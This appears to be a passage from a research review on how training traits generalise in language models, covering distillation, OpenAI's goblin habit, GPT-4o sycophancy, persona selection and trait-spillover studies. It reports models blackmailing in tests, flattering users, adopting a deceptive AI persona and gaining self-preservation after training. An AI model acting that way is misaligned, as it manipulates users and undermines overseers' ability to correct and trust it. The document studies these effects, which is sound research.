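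Next, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts where the Gemini or OLMo answer mentions a date, and treated them differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Largely absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Present |
| None, prompts dropped | OLMo data | Largely absent |

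Comparing the second and third rows helps explain why filtering fails. In both, the student sees none of Gemini's answers to those prompts, but in the second row it also gets 734 examples of how a model without the trait responds. In the third row it gets no examples for those prompts, so its behaviour around dates has to come from its earlier training and from the other 9,266 Gemini answers, which can pass on the same trait.

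The same thing happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts where an answer involves role-play. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, so a student that learns its role-playing also learns to blackmail. Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals were enough to increase it.

The researchers don't know exactly what explains the gap. Gemini's other answers may contain mild versions of the trait that filters miss, or the student may infer a whole persona from those answers. The researchers consider subliminal learning unlikely because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between different models, which weakens this argument, but the transfer was too small to overturn it.

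Unlike the other two traits, negative emotion depended little on which teacher model had written the answers. It fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts. OLMo trained on the same data also showed much less of it than Gemini did, so part of the difference probably comes from pretraining.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users soon complained that it was overfamiliar. When the company checked the model for verbal tics, it found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times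 as frequent with the personality as without it.

The prompt alone didn't explain this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets its researchers checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit spread. However, the same proportional growth can mean very different absolute increases. If mentions rise from 1 to 3 per cent of answers with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent without it, both have tripled, but few users would notice the second increase. This may be why OpenAI's result looks so different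 from that of Zhao and colleagues, whose small models mentioned goblins mostly under the prompt they were trained with.

Distillation probably made the habit worse. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning data, so a word rewarded in one round of training can appear in the training examples for the next. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

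OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the opening of the instruction, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

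### Flattery in GPT-4o

A more serious change in manner came a year earlier, when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

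The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance liked it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results.

### Finding the cause in a released model

In the goblin case, a model's answers became training data for the next model. Small experiments seldom last long enough for that to happen. They also tend to use very uniform data, which Minder and colleagues warn may exaggerate the effects. The goblin case suggests that a narrow reward can affect even a model with very broad training. Real use can also reveal traits nobody thought to test for.

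It is much harder to show what caused these traits. A released model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and a developer can rarely afford to train it again with only one thing changed. OpenAI's goblin report describes no such run, and the company's account of the flattery doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Outsiders can't check either explanation because they don't have the data or the rewards. Causes in pretraining are even harder to test. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by Simon Willison, an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI. Anthropic thinks the model had "likely" learned it from published transcripts of the company's earlier research.

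The same behaviour can also have different causes in different models. Claude 4 models, like Gemini, resorted to blackmail in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged this, directly or through bad generalisation from other tasks. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which was almost all chat, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They think that in such unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining, including science fiction.

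Their evidence comes mostly from trying remedies. For example, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned behaviour in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This result fits their explanation, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples filtered for good behaviour can improve a model only a little. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and used a model judge to keep only those where the assistant behaved well. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

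## Explanations of the spread and attempts to predict it

OpenAI and Anthropic traced their models' unwanted habits only after the habits had appeared, but developers would rather know in advance what else a dataset will change. The best-known general explanation of the spread is that a language model learns many characters from its early training texts and later training selects among them. In late 2026, two research teams tested how much of the spread is predictable.

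### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to imitate many characters because it must predict what many different people would write next in speeches, novels and forum arguments. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. In this account, that training mainly makes characters who would have given the assistant's replies more probable, and other characters less probable, rather than creating new behaviour.

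To predict the effect of a training example, one therefore asks what sort of character would give this reply to this request. Marks and colleagues explain both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting this way, arguing that writing insecure code is evidence of a malicious character only when the user didn't ask for it. They also count plain statements about a character as evidence, citing an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had never trained on German replies.

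Marks and colleagues argue that selecting an existing character is simpler than learning new behaviour, because a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written almost everything in an assistant's training data. The general solution was efficient in experiments by Soligo and colleagues, which fits this argument.

*The persona selection model* makes weaker claims than its name suggests. It accepts that later training can teach new skills, and it describes what training produces as a range of possible characters, so a prompt can still bring out a different one. It also leaves open whether the assistant's character explains everything the model does. In one test, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and a harmful one, and broke off before the result. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task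 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent. The base model showed no clear bias. Because the message is in the user's voice, a change in the assistant's character doesn't easily explain Claude's bias.

### One-star reviews and the prior

For a character $c$ and training texts $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the idea amounts to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto P(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid c)$$

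The prior, $P(c)$, is the character's probability before the new training. All the numbers in the next table are invented. The second column is the prior, and the third is the chance that a restaurant review by this character gives one star.

| Character | Prior | One-star chance | After 1 one-star review | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair about everything | 90% | 10% | 64% | 0.3% |
| Harsh about restaurants only | 2% | 50% | 7% | 20% |
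| Harsh about everything | 8% | 50% | 29% | 80% |

Five reviews almost eliminate the fair character. But the two harsh characters fit the reviews equally well, so the one who is harsh about everything stays four times as probable as the other, even after 50,000 reviews. Suppose that character gives a scathing answer about the tram line 90 per cent of the time, and the other two do so 10 per cent of the time. The trained model will then be scathing about the tram line 74 per cent of the time. Swapping the priors of the two harsh characters lowers this to 26 per cent, with the same reviews and training loss.

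Other data could help tell the two characters apart. Suppose the training set also contains a fair answer about gardening, which the generally harsh character would write only 10 per cent of the time and the others 90 per cent of the time. The probability of the generally harsh character then falls from 80 to about 30 per cent, and a second such answer lowers it to 5 per cent. Real training is far less sensitive to such examples. Soligo and colleagues couldn't confine bad medical advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, although each good answer should make a thoroughly bad adviser much less likely. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning literally is Bayesian updating.

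It's also unclear which prior is right for one-star reviews. Most come from ordinary people who had a bad dinner, and a model could learn this from its earlier training. A model that treats the corpus as the work of 50,000 customers therefore has little reason to favour a character who hates everything. But bad dinners can't plausibly explain the reviews if the model treats them all as replies by one assistant. This might be why Wu and colleagues found the largest effects when a model produced the reactions as its own replies.

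Nobody can directly observe a model's priors, so the account can explain almost any result afterwards. Researchers can test it by changing the priors. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data and found that the resulting assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

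### Truthful speakers in an invented arithmetic

In an older experiment, described in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) controlled the earlier training completely by training a small transformer from scratch on equations, each labelled with the speaker who had produced it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a speaker who used the true meaning of one operator would combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while a speaker who used the false meaning would get 1.

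In the training data, three speakers used all four operators, and four others used only three. The researchers tested how the model completed the second group's equations with the missing operator. They ran two versions, which differed only in the first three speakers.

In the first version, two of those speakers were nearly always right and the third was nearly always wrong. The model extended this consistency to new speakers. It favoured the right answer on the fourth operator for a speaker who had been right about the other three, and the wrong answer for one who had been wrong about them. In the second version, each of the three speakers was right about only two operators, with little overlap between speakers. The model now mostly gave wrong answers about the fourth operator for the most truthful new speaker, apparently because the most similar speaker in its training data was wrong about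 that operator.

The new speakers' own equations followed the same pattern in both versions, so how far their truthfulness generalized depended on the speakers the model had already been trained on, and specifically on whether those who were truthful in one context were also truthful in others. Real text doesn't label its speakers so clearly, but the experiment shows how ordinary next-token training can produce this kind of prior.

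Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA. Its rate of truthful answers to the remaining, factually unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent, while training on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Practice at answering questions can't explain the rise, because training on two ordinary question sets gave rates of 24 and 38 per cent. "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, though, so part of the rise may come from learning to say no. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31 per cent. These results are therefore better evidence for the spread of falsehood than for the spread of truthfulness.

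### What experts expected

By 2023, researchers had seen false answers on some subjects make a model less truthful about others, but few seem to have expected that training on insecure code would make a model praise violence. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the team behind the insecure-code experiment surveyed experts before publishing, and the responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. Soligo and colleagues add that the survey was pre-registered, meaning that the team had fixed its plan in advance. Owain Evans, a member of the team, called it "a little survey" when speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. In the supplement to their paper, Betley and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

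A small survey can't show that the result was unpredictable in principle. But it does show why explaining emergent misalignment is only weak evidence for the persona selection model, since the phenomenon had been known for a year when Marks and colleagues published. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for Beck's model, because they used it to decide in advance where to look for effects.

### Twenty-four traits

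Hunter and colleagues tested predictions on a much larger scale in October 2026. They chose 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy, rule-based ethics and claiming to be sentient, and tried to bring out each one in four ways: a system prompt that asks for the trait, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards the trait. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. After each run, they measured all 24 traits with at least 100 test questions per trait.

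Their spillover score is the change in trait $B$ when they bring out trait $A$:

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after eliciting } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \log\frac{s_p + 0.5}{100.5 - s_p}$$

$s_p$ is the judge's score from 0 to 100 on test question $p$, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms over the original model and all its altered versions. Suppose every score for narcissism rises from 10 to 30 and $\sigma_B$ is 2. The logarithm then rises from −2.15 to −0.84, and the spillover is 0.66.

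Untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Some of the effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10, and fine-tuning it on virtue ethics raised its spitefulness by 0.56.

The next table shows how well various sources predicted the spillover from fine-tuning, measured by rank correlation. A value of 1 means the source ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

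| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
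| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The effect in reverse, of $B$ on $A$ | 0.18 |

The three best predictors all require running experiments. Claude made its predictions after reading the test questions and scoring rules, but not the results. Hunter and colleagues also told it to reason from various theories, including the idea that training shifts a persona, but none led to clearly better predictions than its intuition did.

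Human psychology predicted well which kinds of training would raise or lower narcissism and power-seeking, with correlations of at least 0.49 between predictions and results. For self-preservation, which has no close human counterpart on the scales used, the correlation was −0.14. Spillover from one trait to another also depends on which trait is trained, whereas a correlation between two human traits is the same in both directions. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged.

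The figure of 0.71 is encouraging, but all three models learned from the same example answers and may have picked up the same hints of other traits. Hunter and colleagues removed questions that brought out several traits at once, but natural text always carries such hints. A similar order of effects across models also doesn't mean that one model's numbers hold for another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied prompts that describe a kind of person, such as someone who likes taking risks. They estimated how much a model's assistant training had strengthened or weakened the effect of each attribute. In two of seven model families, these separate estimates were clearly better than a single estimate for all attributes at predicting answers to new questions. Estimates borrowed from another family, even after rescaling, gave no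 significant benefit in any of 42 combinations.

### Training on nothing in particular

Some traits change regardless of what the training is about. To measure this, Hunter and colleagues built three datasets the same way as the others but with no target trait, and fine-tuned each model on them. They also calculated drift, the average change in a trait after fine-tuning on all the other traits.

Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user fell by 0.34 after training on the neutral datasets and by 0.99 on average after training on other traits. Its claims of sentience rose by 0.15 and 0.72, respectively.

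Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its own base model. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Part of what looks like spillover may therefore be the assistant's earlier training wearing off. Drift alone reached 0.58 in the table, which suggests that much of the agreement between models may also arise because the same traits are easily disturbed in each, rather than because the traits affect one another in the same way.

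In an earlier version of the experiment, the team fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. The copies' traits shifted strongly towards those of the model that wrote their training answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but the match was no better than chance for Nemotron. So even with neutral data, the result of a study like this one can depend on which model wrote the training answers.

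### Why the training method matters

Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same traits produced spillover onto other traits with a correlation of only 0.42. The correlation was higher between different models trained with the same method, at 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning. Under a strong version of the persona account, the two methods should agree much more closely, because the selected character determines everything else. If both methods make a model narcissistic, for example, both should produce the same other traits.

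The effect of $B$ on $A$ predicted the effect of $A$ on $B$ fairly well with reinforcement learning (0.56) but hardly at all with fine-tuning (0.18).

The account could still hold if the two methods supply different evidence. Fine-tuning used answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, in that model's style, while reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the model in training had written itself. The two sets of answers could therefore imply two different narcissistic authors. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the account much less useful for prediction, because a developer would have to know what every incidental detail of the training text implies about its author. Chance may also have lowered the correlation between the methods, since each combination had only one run, though it would have lowered the correlations between models too.

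Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete. In their data, the traits formed the same three clusters in all three models. Power-seeking grouped with narcissism and sycophancy, care for the user with agreeableness, and cooperation with honesty and rule-based ethics. This pattern looks like a structure of characters rather than a single scale from good to evil.

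### From one subject to another

In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues asked the narrower question of how often a model that gives unsafe advice about medicine will also give unsafe advice about home repairs. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with many settings and compared the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject with the rates on others.

For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line after a transformation called the probit:

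$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, the bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1, and 16 per cent becomes −1. The slope $\beta$ shows how strongly the two rates move together. With an invented intercept of $\alpha = -0.5$ and a slope of $\beta = 0.6$, the calculation goes like this:

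| Unsafe answers on medicine | Probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Predicted unsafe answers on home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

Changing the learning rate, the amount of training or the size of the adapter mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduce the spread mainly by making the model learn less. On the invented line, a developer who wants at most 10 per cent unsafe answers about home repairs has to accept about 10 per cent on medicine too. That would defeat the purpose of the training if the medical behaviour were worth teaching.

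Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line as a forecast by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In 7 of 50 tests, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The worst result was for OLMo-3, whose unsafe advice about cooking hardly varied after training on extreme sports.

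The fit is good partly because the learning rates ranged over six orders of magnitude, so some models had barely learned anything and others gave unsafe advice almost every time. Across such a range, almost any two related rates will rise together. The error in percentage points is more useful to a developer than the fit, and a prediction with a 10-point error is accurate enough to warn of a serious problem but not to certify that a model is safe.

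The line also held under Betley and colleagues' stricter scoring. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4 per cent were unsafe by the first standard and 4.3 per cent were misaligned by the stricter one. Most of what spread was therefore careless advice, such as telling a beginner to skip protective gear, and much less was the open malice seen in the insecure-code models.

### Training only the later layers

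Training different layers did change the slope. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In OLMo-3, for example, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 when the whole model was trained, and 0.69 when only the last three layers were trained.

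A shallower slope doesn't always mean less spread. Two lines with the same intercept cross at an in-domain rate of 50 per cent, and below that rate the shallower one predicts more unsafe answers outside the trained domain. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. When both models had in-domain rates of at least 50 per cent, the median reduction was 28 points. Training the last layers therefore helps most when a model has learned the trait well, which is when spread matters most.

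This effect may have little to do with personas. The team fine-tuned a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. Early layers again gave steeper lines than late ones, even though reading comprehension isn't a character trait.

Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely. A model that flattered users about law did so about equally often on finance or sport, whichever layers the researchers had trained. The median $R^2$ for a new model was 0.94, although the typical error was about 10 points. The training data may explain part of this spread. In the published examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, and the assistant agrees. If the test questions have the same form, moving from law to finance changes less than moving from medicine to home repairs.

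### Which part of the spread is predictable

The two studies predict different things, so they need not contradict each other, although Hunter and colleagues call generalisation hard to predict and Mukherjee and colleagues describe a simple line. Mukherjee and colleagues follow one known trait from subject to subject, while Hunter and colleagues try to predict which of 23 other traits will change. Their scores aren't directly comparable either, since one measures the error in a rate and the other measures only whether the effects are in the right order.

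Predicting how far a known trait will spread is easier, because a developer can measure the trait on the trained subject, and much of its variation on other subjects depends on how well the model has learned it. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes some success in training small models to predict how harmful a fine-tuned model's answers would be across 100 areas of advice. The method worked with a model of 4 billion parameters but not with one of 0.5 billion.

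Predicting which other traits narrow training will change requires knowing how the traits are connected in that model. So far the best method is to run the same training on a different model and see which traits change. Signals inside the model don't reliably help, since in *An Emergent Mirage* they shifted back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Domingues and colleagues found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour, so even a correct forecast of the overall rate can miss something important. A line fitted to other models might predict roughly how often the one-star model will be scathing about hotels or trams, but its developer would still have to test whether it has also become less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests.
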